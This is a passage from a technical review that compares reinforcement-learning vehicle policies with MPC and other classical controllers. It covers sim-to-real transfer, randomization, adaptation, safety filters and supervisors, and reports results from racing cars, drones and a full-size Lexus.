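The policy set the fastest lap, but its mean lap time was only 0.036 s shorter than the MPC's. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.044 s, given standard deviations of 0.10 s for the policy's lap times and 0.17 s for the MPC's. The MPC also had less than half the policy's off-track error. These results show that a policy trained only in simulation can match a carefully built MPC on a real car, but not that it is faster on average.

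Both were faster than the human, who had two hours of practice and drove on a more slippery surface than championship tracks usually have.

### Actuator lag and the choice of command

Leaving the actuator lag out of the simulator slowed the policy's mean lap by 1.02 s, or 18%. That is 28 times the gap between the policy and the MPC. The policy trained with lag learned to start steering before each bend, while the policy trained without it steered too late.

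The policy trained without lag was slow, but it left the track less than the standard policy did. An inaccurate simulator can therefore make a policy slower without making it lose control.

Success on the real car also depended on how the policy controlled wheel speed. The standard policy commands the rate at which the wheel speed should change. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained a second policy to command the wheel speed directly, and it earned about the same reward in simulation. On the real car, however, it often went more than 20 cm over the edge of the track and could not complete ten laps without crashing. The simulated rewards did not reveal this problem because sudden jumps in commanded speed did little harm in the simulator.

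### How much randomization helped

Czechmanowski and colleagues also tested domain randomization. At the start of each training episode, they multiplied parameters of the vehicle model by random factors with a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. They varied only the friction between tires and track in one series, and all the vehicle parameters, including mass and weight distribution, in the other. Each policy drove 20 laps.

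As friction randomization increased, lap times tended to rise and off-track error tended to fall. The paper graphs the slowdown but does not give it in seconds. Varying all the parameters made the policies slower than varying friction alone, and also increased the off-track error. The researchers attribute the slower laps to the policy's lack of memory. As in the earlier example of hidden friction, a policy without memory has to use one driving style for every condition it might be in.

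The policy chosen for comparison with the MPC was trained with a standard deviation of 0.02 in friction, so friction was within 4% of the fitted value in about 95% of its training episodes. A wet road can reduce friction by far more than 4%, and the study did not include tests on wet roads.

### New hardware on a familiar track

All training and testing took place on the same track layout, so the study tests transfer to hardware but not to new roads. The policy in the last row of the table received its distance along the track but no information about upcoming bends, so it could only learn this particular layout. Its mean lap time was still within 0.05 s of the standard policy's, so a test on one track cannot show whether a policy has learned to drive or has only memorized the circuit.

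The observations were also unusually good, because cameras around the track measured the car's position and orientation, and a filter computed its velocity from those measurements. A road car has no such system, so the study provides little evidence about errors in state estimation.

*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) tested a simulation-trained policy on a one-tenth-scale car. The policy steers from current distance measurements, without a map or a planned path. It drove on unfamiliar physical tracks, including a corner at an angle absent from training, and lapped 26% faster than a classical geometric controller. However, geometric controllers need careful tuning for each track and are a weaker benchmark than an MPC with an identified model.

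### Sixty outdoor runs at walking pace

Before 2025, real small-scale cars usually went faster with model-based controllers than with learned ones. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work on one-tenth-scale cars and compared common methods in simulation. The fastest method used a controller to track a trajectory optimized in advance.

An outdoor study from the same year shows how differently controllers can perform when moved from simulation to a real vehicle. In *A Study on the Use of Simulation in Synthesizing Path-Following Control Policies*, Zhang, Caldararu and colleagues (2024) prepared four controllers in simulation for a one-sixth-scale vehicle moving at 1 m/s. They tuned a PID controller, checked an MPC, and trained two small networks by imitation, one on the MPC's commands and one on a human's. The training paths were a straight line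 and circles of 2, 5 and 25 m radius in both directions.

Each controller then drove each of three outdoor paths five times, for a total of 60 runs. Two paths were on frozen grass and one was on concrete. The table gives the mean lateral error in meters, first in simulation and then on the real vehicle.

| Controller | Distorted circle | Lane change and curves | Long parking-lot loop |
|---|---|---|---|
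| MPC | 0.095 → 0.105 | 0.104 → 0.103 | 0.032 → 0.089 |
| Network imitating the MPC | 0.067 → 0.225 | 0.057 → 0.273 | 0.036 → 0.163 |
| PID | 0.078 → 0.267 | 0.071 → 0.317 | 0.056 → 0.139 |
| Network imitating a human | 0.140 → 0.511 | 0.173 → 0.663 | 0.082 → 0.405 |

Every run reached the end of its path. On the first two paths, the MPC was less accurate in simulation than both the PID controller and the network that imitated it, but on the real vehicle it had less than half their error. Learning alone does not explain the loss of accuracy, because the PID controller has no learned parts and its error grew about as much as that of the MPC-trained network. At 1 m/s the tires were far from their limit, so more likely causes are errors in the steering response or in the measured position and heading, which the simulation had supplied exactly.

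A different simulated test predicted the real results better. The researchers started the vehicle 1.5 to 2.5 m to the side of a straight path, pointing up to 45° away from it, and measured how long it took to return. Over 100 random starts, the MPC averaged 5.5 s, the MPC-trained network and the PID controller 6.6 s each, and the human-trained network 9.4 s. Errors on an ordinary path had hidden these differences because the vehicle rarely strayed far enough to need a strong correction.

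### The argument from drone racing

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) offers an influential explanation for why RL can cope better with an inaccurate model. The study used three controllers to race a quadrotor drone through a series of gates. The first was an MPC that tracked a time-optimal trajectory, which specifies where the drone should be at each moment. The second was an MPC that followed a path but set its own timing (contouring control). The third was an RL policy rewarded for getting closer to the next gate and penalized slightly for rotating and heavily for crashing.

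The researchers prepared all three controllers with a simple drone model. They then tested the controllers on that model with altered thrust and drag, on a more realistic simulated drone, and on a real drone. The simulated tests used 50 starting positions and a 40 ms delay. The table gives the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
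| Simple model, altered thrust and drag | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust throughout the flight. If the motors deliver less than the model predicts, the drone falls behind and has no spare thrust to catch up. The planned position keeps moving ahead, so the MPC tries to track states that the drone can no longer reach and may cut a corner and hit a gate. After a deviation, the policy steers the drone from its current position toward the next gate, because it doesn't follow a timed trajectory.

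Two further experiments separated the effect of the training method from that of the objective. In the first, Song and colleagues trained an RL policy to track the trajectory with the same cost as the MPC. The MPC tracked more accurately on both simulated drones, so RL was not the better optimizer, and both controllers failed when the dynamics were realistic. In the second, they trained two policies with the same RL algorithm and no domain randomization, one to track the trajectory and the other to make progress through the gates. Only the policy trained to make progress passed all the gates with realistic dynamics. They concluded that RL won because it optimized the task directly instead of tracking a planned trajectory.

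Planned trajectories can still be made robust by leaving some thrust unused. In earlier work, the trajectory-tracking MPC flew a real drone without failures at 6.12 s per lap, using trajectories planned with a lower thrust limit. An expert-tuned contouring controller took 5.8 s and the RL policy 5.35 s. RL's advantage in this task was therefore that it was both reliable and fast. The comparison did not include a robust or adaptive MPC.

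### Whether the argument carries over to cars

The argument applies to a car only if the controller is free to choose its path. A racing driver may take any fast line, but a car on a public road has to stay in its lane and usually has to follow a path that a planner has checked for obstacles. Most steering policies in the earlier comparisons, including Sabaa and Emam's, also earned reward for staying close to a given path, so they did not have the freedom that helped the drone.

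The argument also depends on the planned motion using nearly all the available force. Sabaa and Emam's speed plan caps sideways acceleration at 2.5 m/s², so a car on a dry road with μ = 0.9 uses less than a third of its grip. That leaves ample grip for feedback to bring the car back to its trajectory. The argument is much stronger for racing and emergency maneuvers, or for an ordinary bend that turns out to be icy.

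The explanation also requires that the model-based controller be unable to pursue the task directly. The MPC of Czechmanowski and colleagues had no planned trajectory to follow, and its objective was almost the same as the policy's. On average, it was less than 1% slower than the policy. The explanation predicts this small difference, but the car's model was also more accurate than the simple drone model, which would have helped the MPC anyway.

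Finally, a reward has to cover everything the planned path would have handled. For a drone in an empty arena, that is mostly passing through gates and avoiding collisions. On a road, a policy that leaves the planned path would itself have to account for oncoming cars, pedestrians and traffic rules.

### Training on the real car

Training on the vehicle avoids the gap between simulator and car. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) did this in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* with a one-tenth-scale race car that located itself using onboard LiDAR and motion sensors. Their main version used residual RL, in which a policy adds a correction to an ordinary controller's command. Evans and colleagues had noted a year earlier that residual policies for these cars had not yet run on physical vehicles.

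The conventional controller was MAP, a form of pure pursuit with a lookup table for tire behavior. The learned policy could change MAP's steering angle by up to 0.15 rad and its speed by −0.5 to +2 m/s. Whenever the car left the track or pointed too far from the direction of the reference line, MAP took over and brought it back, and then learning resumed. Training with the RL algorithm SAC ran on the car's own processor and lasted one battery charge, 20 to 33 minutes.

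The researchers trained three policies from scratch for each combination of track and tires. The tires had a friction coefficient of about 1.01 or 0.75. After training, each policy drove until it had completed 20 laps without crossing the boundary. The table gives mean lap times in seconds.

| Track and tires | MPC | MAP | MAP with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-track, high grip | 11.95 | 10.50 | 9.56 |
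| C-track, low grip | 13.25 | 13.45 | 12.50 |
| Y-track, high grip | 10.04 | 8.62 | 7.97 |

The learned correction made MAP 7 to 9% faster but led to more boundary crossings. The policies with the correction crossed the boundary two, one and six times in the three conditions, while the MPC crossed it once in total and MAP alone never crossed it. Most crossings were slight cuts at corners. The MPC is a weak benchmark here because it was 14 to 16% slower on high-grip tires than MAP, a much simpler controller.

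Policies trained on the car did not transfer reliably to a new track. Hildisch and colleagues tested the three policies trained on the C-track on the Y-track, with the same tires. One beat MAP after a single collision, but the other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the test. After another battery charge of training on the Y-track, all three drove well, with a mean lap time of 7.93 s. The change of tires was not a comparable test of robustness, because the policies were trained afresh on each set.

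A version without MAP needed 82 minutes of training on the high-grip C-track. It then averaged 9.97 s per lap, 5% faster than with MAP, with four boundary violations.

### Recovering from a skid

Drifting is another way to test a policy near the limits of grip. Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues trained policies for formula drift, a motorsport in which drivers hold their cars in long controlled slides. Instead of a reference trajectory, they used recorded driving data and ideas about tire energy. Their policies, like the standard policy of Czechmanowski and colleagues, set the rate of change of a command, and the vehicle adds up the changes. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), a policy controls each wheel's speed as well as the steering. The simulator varies the tire parameters, starting conditions and paths, and adds disturbances, to prepare the policy for a physical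 vehicle.

*Race to Recovery* directly compares a learned controller with a geometric one on hardware. The researchers fitted 29 simulator parameters, including the lag in steering and speed, to recordings from a one-tenth-scale car. During training, they varied the least certain actuator parameters and the four most influential tire parameters, usually by about 5%. Plastic tire covers on a smooth epoxy floor made the car slide at low speed.

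In each run, recorded commands put the car into a skid, and then either the policy or a Stanley controller had to straighten it within a lane 2.2 m wide. Sideslip in the table is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves.

| Start | Sideslip | Turning rate | Stanley recoveries | Policy recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −6° | 45°/s | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Medium | −19° | 92°/s | 4 of 30 | 28 of 29 |
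| Hard | 28° | −120°/s | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Recovery training used starts with at most 20° of sideslip and a turning rate of at most 45°/s, and the hard start exceeded both limits. Similar slides had probably occurred earlier, when the policy was trained to race. In simulation, a policy that skipped race training and began recovery training from a wider range of starts recovered less often, so the wider range did not make up for the missing practice in controlling a slide.

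The researchers gave Stanley a constant speed, so it could only steer, while the policy could also brake and accelerate. They compared the policy with a nonlinear MPC only in simulation. The policy recovered from 109 of 294 skids, the MPC from 43 and Stanley from 38. Most of the skids were far more severe than those in recovery training. The MPC used a simpler tire model that ignored how braking reduces sideways grip, and the researchers do not claim to have beaten the best MPC for drifting.

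### Full-size cars

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a plain neural policy with an MPC on a full-size car. The closest is *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (Zhang, Schwan and colleagues, 2026), which compares two MPCs. In the first, a neural network trained in simulation with RL and domain randomization sets the cost terms according to the car's situation, and the MPC then plans as usual. The second is a nominal MPC without this training.

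Both controllers drove a Lexus LC500 on a closed course with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The MPC with learned costs completed all four of its trials, passing the puddle 12 times, while the nominal MPC spun in all four of its trials. They approached the puddle at similar speeds, so the learned version did not succeed simply by slowing down beforehand. If both were equally likely to spin, the chance that all four spins in the eight trials would occur with the nominal MPC is 1 in 70. After only four successful trials, the learned version's failure rate could still be as high as 53%, by the formula used earlier for runs without failures. The result is good evidence that training can make an MPC cope better with a sudden loss of grip, but it does not show how a policy without an MPC, or a robust or adaptive MPC, would have performed.

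Steinecker and colleagues had their learned policy drive only a virtual car, which obeys the no-slip bicycle equations. A Stanley controller steers the real car along the virtual car's trajectory. The virtual car pauses for a step if the real car falls too far behind and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead. On a 1.9 km paved route at up to 11 m/s, the real car stayed within 2.9 cm of the virtual trajectory on average.

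With this arrangement, the tracking controller has to handle the mismatch in vehicle dynamics instead of the policy. It also brings back the planned trajectory that Song and colleagues identified as a weakness. The car had enough grip to follow the trajectory at urban speeds on dry pavement. Steinecker and colleagues expect the method to tolerate changes in tires, friction and weather, but they did not vary any of these. They also warn that it may fail when the car drifts.

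## Training, adaptation and combined controllers for changed conditions

Engineers can prepare a policy for changed conditions by varying the simulated conditions it trains on, letting it adapt while it drives, or combining it with a model-based controller. Varied training helps mainly with conditions that resemble the simulated ones. Adaptation takes time, and the car may drive badly until the policy has adapted. A combined controller relies on a vehicle model, which can be wrong.

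### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization changes what training maximizes and leaves the form of the policy alone. Before each episode, the simulator draws parameters ξ, such as mass and friction, from a distribution ρ that the designer has chosen. Training then looks for the weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[R(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ρ

where R(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected return on the plant with parameters ξ. The method has a predecessor in robust control, the scenario approach. There, as *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) explains, the designer draws a set of plants once at the outset instead of drawing a new one for every episode.

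Designers can randomize anything the simulator represents. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass, friction, actuator strength, delays, sensor noise and outside forces. It notes that randomization can make the policy more robust within or near the trained range but does not guarantee robustness under arbitrary conditions. Sabaa and Emam's noise test fits this pattern, since the policy's error rose steeply once the noise went well beyond the trained level.

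Because the objective is an average, a rare condition has little effect on it. In the earlier example of the 20 m bend, if fewer than about 5% of the training roads were slippery, the best policy left the road on every slippery one. Longer training would not help, because that policy is already optimal for its objective.

A wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator, but it also makes learning harder and can make the policy more cautious, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The race car of Czechmanowski and colleagues tended to lap more slowly with more randomization. The usual advice is therefore to measure the vehicle first and randomize only what remains uncertain. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of a four-legged robot in which randomizing the dynamics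 was not enough. The policy transferred only after the researchers also improved their model of the motors.

Simulation scores may not show whether a policy needed randomization in training. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization had a survival rate of 95% in simulation, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies trained with it. Its simulated test was easier, however, because the researchers had switched off randomization and noise there too. On the physical robot, this policy caused strong vibrations and the robot fell immediately.

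### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a second network, the opponent, which learns to disturb the car. The goal is to find

max over θ of min over φ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for the opponent's. The opponent can add a disturbance of limited size at each step.

Suppose an opponent could choose the road surface in the bend example. It would always choose the slippery one, where the reward is −86.7 at 13.3 m/s (the speed minus the penalty of 100 for leaving the road) and 7.7 at 7.7 m/s. The policy would therefore slow down however rare slippery roads were, and would take every dry bend 5.6 m/s slower than it could. This protects against only the disturbances within the opponent's limits, and it depends on training finding the worst of them. A compromise is to draw many plants at random and train only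 on those where the policy does worst.

An early steering study shows that this kind of training can easily go wrong. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car that had to keep or change lanes on an empty, straight road. The opponent could alter the steering by up to 4° and the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s², 20% of the car's own limits.

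At first, the opponent's reward was the negative of the policy's, which led the opponent to apply the largest disturbance almost all the time. Some policies became too cautious, some never recovered from early failures, and some coped only with that one disturbance. The researchers therefore gave the opponent a bonus for staying below its disturbance limit. In another variation, the policy trained against an average of the opponent's past behavior instead of the opponent's latest version.

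Ma and colleagues then changed the car in two tests. In the first, they drew the distance from the center of mass to each axle from a range of 0.5 to 2.5 m. The paper gives the distance used in training as 1.5 m in one place and 1 m in another. In the second, they limited the change in steering to 4.5° per 0.05 s step. This mild limit is about four times the steering rate that Sabaa and Emam allowed.

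Only the policy trained with both the bonus and the averaging was safer than an ordinary RL policy, though it drove slightly less efficiently. Most of the other adversarial policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. The ordinary policy trained without disturbances, so the study does not show whether training against an opponent works better than training with random disturbances.

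A limited disturbance can also imitate only some changes to a car. A 50% longer wheelbase weakens the steering by about a third. An opponent limited to 4° could reproduce that effect for steering angles up to about 12°, but not the loss of most of the tires' grip.

### Policies with memory

A policy with memory can adapt without changing its weights. A recurrent policy keeps a set of numbers, called its internal state, which it updates with each observation and uses to compute the next command. If the car drifts left while the policy commands straight wheels, the policy can record the drift in its internal state and correct for it in later commands.

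*Zero-shot Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy Transfer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Tang and Tomizuka, 2018) describes two methods that robotics researchers had tried to account for a robot's parameters. One uses a recurrent policy meant to identify the parameters implicitly from the robot's recent motion. The other estimates them explicitly and passes them to the policy.

Memory helps a policy only if training is varied, because a policy trained on a single simulated car has no differences to identify. A recurrent policy therefore covers roughly the same range of cars as the domain randomization used to train it, but it can adapt its driving to each car in that range. Xu and colleagues object that these methods handle changed parameters but not outside forces such as wind. Like adaptive MPC, a recurrent policy learns little about grip on a straight road.

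### Fine-tuning while driving

Online fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so in principle it can respond to changes that training never included. Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, first trained recurrent policies to imitate human drivers and then updated them at every step while they drove. After each command, their method computes

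δ = r + γv′ − v

where r is the reward and v and v′ are a second network's predictions of future reward before and after the command. A positive δ means that the step went better than predicted.

Each weight then changes by αδe. The learning rate α is about one millionth, and e records how much the weight influenced recent commands. This record fades by 6% per step, so a command's influence on it halves after about 11 steps, or just over a tenth of a second on the real car. The method updates the record as the car drives, so it does not need to store past episodes. A penalty pulls the weights toward their original values.

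The researchers created a distribution shift by adding a constant offset to the steering. In CarRacing, a simple driving game in which the policy sees images of the track, the offset was 0.2 rad. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation for three kinds of recurrent network.

| Network | No offset | Offset, before fine-tuning | Offset, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LrcSSM | −363 ± 243 | −391 ± 165 | −88 ± 441 |
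| LRU | 181 ± 399 | −290 ± 433 | −116 ± 10 |
| CT-RNN | −230 ± 315 | −423 ± 391 | 143 ± 502 |

The mean reward rose for all three, by 303, 174 and 566 points, but many of the differences in the table are smaller than the standard deviations. The offset had barely reduced the LrcSSM policies' reward, and the LRU policies did not return to their original reward. In a separate test, fine-tuning also raised rewards when there was no offset, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to drive the track better rather than adapting to the offset.

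In the real-vehicle tests, a one-tenth-scale car followed a taped line on a laboratory floor using an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of ordinary images. After about 100 seconds, Lemmel and colleagues shifted the steering by 0.1 rad, about 19% of its range. They report three such runs, all with CT-RNN policies. In the last run, sunlight also entered the room.

| Run | Reward on last lap before the shift | First full lap after it | Best lap after it |
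|---|---|---|---|
| Steering offset | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering offset | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering offset and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

Even the best laps regained only 47%, 27% and 12% of the lost reward, although the paper describes the final rewards as comparable to the initial ones. A person had to step in whenever the car strayed far from the line.

The car computed its reward by locating itself on a map and measuring its distance and heading relative to the line. A model-based controller could have steered directly from these measurements, and offset-free MPC is designed to remove constant errors of this kind. The study did not include such a controller. Adaptive MPC changes a few physically meaningful parameters, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight in the policy, so test results from before a drive may no longer apply to the policy in control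 at the end of it.

### The claim that combinations are safe

A combined controller is meant to have the performance of a learned policy and the safety of a model-based controller. Lelkó, Németh and Gáspár (2024) argue that their design does, in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Vehicle Control for Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Tracking*. But a safety guarantee derived from a model applies to the real car only if the model's errors stay within the margin the designer allowed.

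On the 20 m bend, for example, a safety check that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.9 would allow 12 m/s, and the car would run wide if the coefficient were really 0.3. A check that assumes 0.3 would prevent this but would also limit the car to 7.7 m/s on dry roads. Robust MPC has the same trade-off.

### A robust tracker beneath a learned planner

In one type of combined controller, a learned policy plans a trajectory and a model-based controller steers the car along it. Xu and colleagues trained a PPO policy on a simulated nominal car. During a drive, their system repeatedly simulates the policy driving that nominal car a short distance and uses the resulting trajectory as the reference for the actual car. Steinecker and colleagues later used a similar approach with a virtual car.

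The tracking controller includes a disturbance observer. The observer computes the steering angle that would have produced the measured motion on the nominal car, and treats any difference from the commanded angle as a disturbance to cancel. For example, if the steering has only 80% of its modeled effect, a command of 0.10 rad turns the car as 0.08 rad should. The observer adds the missing 0.02 rad, which raises the command to 0.12 rad. The next correction raises it to 0.124 rad, and it settles at 0.125 rad, where the car turns as planned. The real observer also filters out rapid fluctuations and accounts for delay.

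The researchers tested ten simulated cars whose geometry, mass, tires and friction differed from the nominal values by up to 20%. In lane changes, the policy alone lasted an average of 776 of 1,000 steps, but with the tracker every run reached 1,000. With the tracker, the policy also completed every run under a side force of 5,000 N, while the policy alone averaged 735 steps when it had to avoid an obstacle. The policy had trained on one car without randomization, so these results do not show how much a tracker would add to a policy with broader training.

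Robust control theory can guarantee that such a tracker is stable for a linear car with bounded model errors. Xu and colleagues simulated a nonlinear car and left the stability guarantee to later work. They also assume that the planned trajectory still suits the task and that the actual car can follow it. On an icy bend, the car cannot follow a trajectory planned for a dry road, however well the observer estimates the disturbance.

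### A predictive safety filter above a learned policy

A safety filter receives the policy's command before the vehicle does and changes it only if necessary. A predictive filter solves a small MPC problem at every step:

minimize (u₀ − u_L)², subject to all predicted states staying within the safety limits

where u_L is the policy's command and u₀ is the first command of the filter's plan. If the policy's command is safe according to the model, the filter leaves it unchanged.

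*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) distinguishes predictive safety filters from two other methods. Reachability analysis computes the safe states in advance and gives worst-case guarantees, but becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. Control barrier functions need less computation during driving, but the designer must first find a suitable function.

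In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) applied a predictive filter to drifting in the CarSim simulator. A DDPG policy chose the curvature for the car to follow and a friction coefficient for the vehicle model. The filter adjusted the curvature to keep the predicted lateral error below 1.5 m and the predicted heading error below 0.2 rad. A separate MPC then set the steering and drive force.

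With the filter, the learned planner had a mean lateral error 26% lower than without it and 50% lower than an MPC planner. It also needed 3.6 times less computing time than the MPC planner. The researchers also used the filter in training, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from corrections during the final drive.

The researchers then tried three new tracks without retraining the policy or retuning the MPC planner. The table gives the lateral RMSE in meters.

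| Track | Radius, start to end (m) | MPC planner | Learned planner with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 to 20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Test 1 | 45 to 20 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Test 2 | 40 to 25 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Test 3 | 45 to 20 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The learned planner was more accurate on every track, but its error doubled or tripled on the new ones, while the MPC planner's rose by at most 47%. The new tracks involved only small changes in the path, and Zhou and colleagues did not report a test with changed road friction.

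Early in their training runs, the filter failed to enforce its own limits. It corrected the policy heavily, but lateral errors still reached 5 m, which ended episodes. The filter's model assumes that speed, sideslip and turning rate stay constant over its prediction horizon. This assumption is reasonable in a steady drift but least accurate when the drift breaks down, which is when the filter matters most. The researchers suggest that designers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time, but the car would then lose its protection in unfamiliar situations.

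A filter can also fail when its model is correct. In *Energy-Aware Path Following*, Sabaa and Emam (2026) used the same equations for the filter and the simulated car, but the filter did not keep every run from an extreme start inside the corridor. From ordinary starts, it barely changed the lateral error. They do not regard the filter as a formal safety certificate.

Jun and Joa also used the same model for the filter and the car, in 100 simulated parking scenarios. The car had no collisions with their filter, but this test could not show the effect of a wrong model. It did show that a safe car can still fail to park. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the route that the policy initially preferred, and the car never reached a parking space with a filter that considered only this route. Jun and Joa's filter weighed four possible routes together. With this filter and the longer prediction horizon,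 the car parked in 99 of the 100 scenarios.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test of its safety filter on a real vehicle, with a human driver in place of a policy. The filter slowed the car before a bend and kept it on the track. In a simulation of the driver's original commands, the car ran off the outer edge. This is evidence that a filter can work on hardware, but not that it would still work if the road became slippery.

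### Learned settings for pure pursuit

A policy can also adjust a model-based controller's settings and leave the steering calculation to that controller. In *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel trained a PPO policy to choose a lookahead distance between 0.35 and 4 m and a gain between 0.45 and 1.15. The policy's inputs are the car's speed and the curvature of the path at three points. Each new setting combines 20% of the policy's choice with 80% of the previous setting, so the settings change gradually.

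The researchers trained the policy on one simulated track and tested it on two others. For each controller, they used the fastest speed profile at which it completed all ten laps. On a real one-tenth-scale car, every controller received the same speed profile, with a maximum of 6 m/s. The table gives mean lap times in seconds.

| Controller | Montreal, simulated | Yas Marina, simulated | Real car |
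|---|---|---|---|
| Learned lookahead and gain | 32.85 | 45.10 | 9.46 |
| Learned lookahead only | 33.23 | 46.04 | 9.61 |
| Lookahead proportional to speed | 34.25 | 46.41 | 9.72 |
| Fixed lookahead | 41.35 | 52.97 | 9.85 |
| MPC | 48.06 | 64.01 | 15.42 |

On the two simulated tracks, most of the improvement over a fixed lookahead came from varying the lookahead with speed, which needs no learning. The full learned version was another 3 to 4% faster. On the real car, the speed rule gave only a third of the improvement, but the learned version was just 0.26 s faster than the rule, which is about the size of the lap-to-lap variation.

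The MPC is a weak benchmark. It planned only 0.8 s ahead with a no-slip model. On the real car, it was 57% slower than pure pursuit with a fixed lookahead, even though both used the same speed profile. This suggests a problem with its tuning or implementation rather than a limit of predictive control.

Keeping the pure pursuit formula makes each steering command easy to interpret but does not guarantee stability. For a target point 0.2 m to the side, the permitted settings allow commands from about 0.01 rad to the limit of 0.35 rad. The car weaves if the lookahead is too short and cuts corners if it is too long. A simple rule takes over if the policy's output arrives too late, but not if the output arrives on time and is bad.

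### Learned settings for MPC

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to the MPC that drove the Lexus through puddles, using a neural network to set its cost weights. To train the network, they calculated how a small change in a weight would change the optimal command. This derivative jumps whenever the plan reaches or leaves a limit, so they replaced each limit with a penalty that rises smoothly near it. In an initial simulated test, this training took seven minutes, while training the same kind of controller with PPO took more than five hours.

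Before the Lexus test, the researchers randomized the dry friction coefficient between about 0.9 and 1.2 and placed puddles with a coefficient of 0.6 at random points on the track. The MPC's own model contained no puddles, and neither the network nor the MPC received the true friction. Under these conditions, training raised the penalties on sideslip and turning rate to about 100 times the hand-tuned values on average. On the real track, sideslip never exceeded 4.2° with the learned weights, while the hand-tuned MPC reached between 35° and 169° in its four spins.

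The combined controller's added robustness came from training on puddles, not from its model-based part, which spun in every trial when it drove alone. Fixed weights tuned on the same simulated puddles might have worked too, but the researchers compared the learned weights only with the original hand-tuned ones. The controller also lacks a hard guarantee, since its plans may violate limits in exchange for a penalty, and ice would be far outside its training range.

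### Supervisors

A supervisor chooses between a learned policy and a model-based controller, or limits how far the policy can depart from that controller. Lubars and colleagues used a supervisor for merging that switched to a planner when the policy's commands looked unsafe. Switching can guarantee safety only if it happens while the backup can still recover control of the car. The switch can also disturb the car, as López Pulgarín and colleagues found when their controllers took over from a human driver.

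Lelkó and colleagues avoid abrupt switches by blending the commands:

u = u_R + Δ

where u_R is the command of a robust controller and Δ is a correction toward the policy's command. For steering, Δ has to stay between −0.15 and 0.15. If the robust controller asks for 0.05 and the policy for 0.30, the car therefore receives 0.20. The supervisor also reduces the correction if a simplified model predicts a lateral error above 0.4 m within the next two steps.

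The robust controller uses H-infinity design, which can guarantee stability against disturbances of limited size. The designer can extend this guarantee to any policy, however badly trained, by treating the policy's correction as such a disturbance. The car's behavior must still stay within the errors that the robust design allows for.

In a simulation of a one-tenth-scale car, the lateral error stayed below 0.4 m with the supervisor but reached almost 0.8 m with the policy alone. Limiting the policy also slowed the car, which took 35 s to complete the section of track instead of 32 s. Lelkó and colleagues did not report a run with the robust controller alone, so the benefit of including the policy is unclear.
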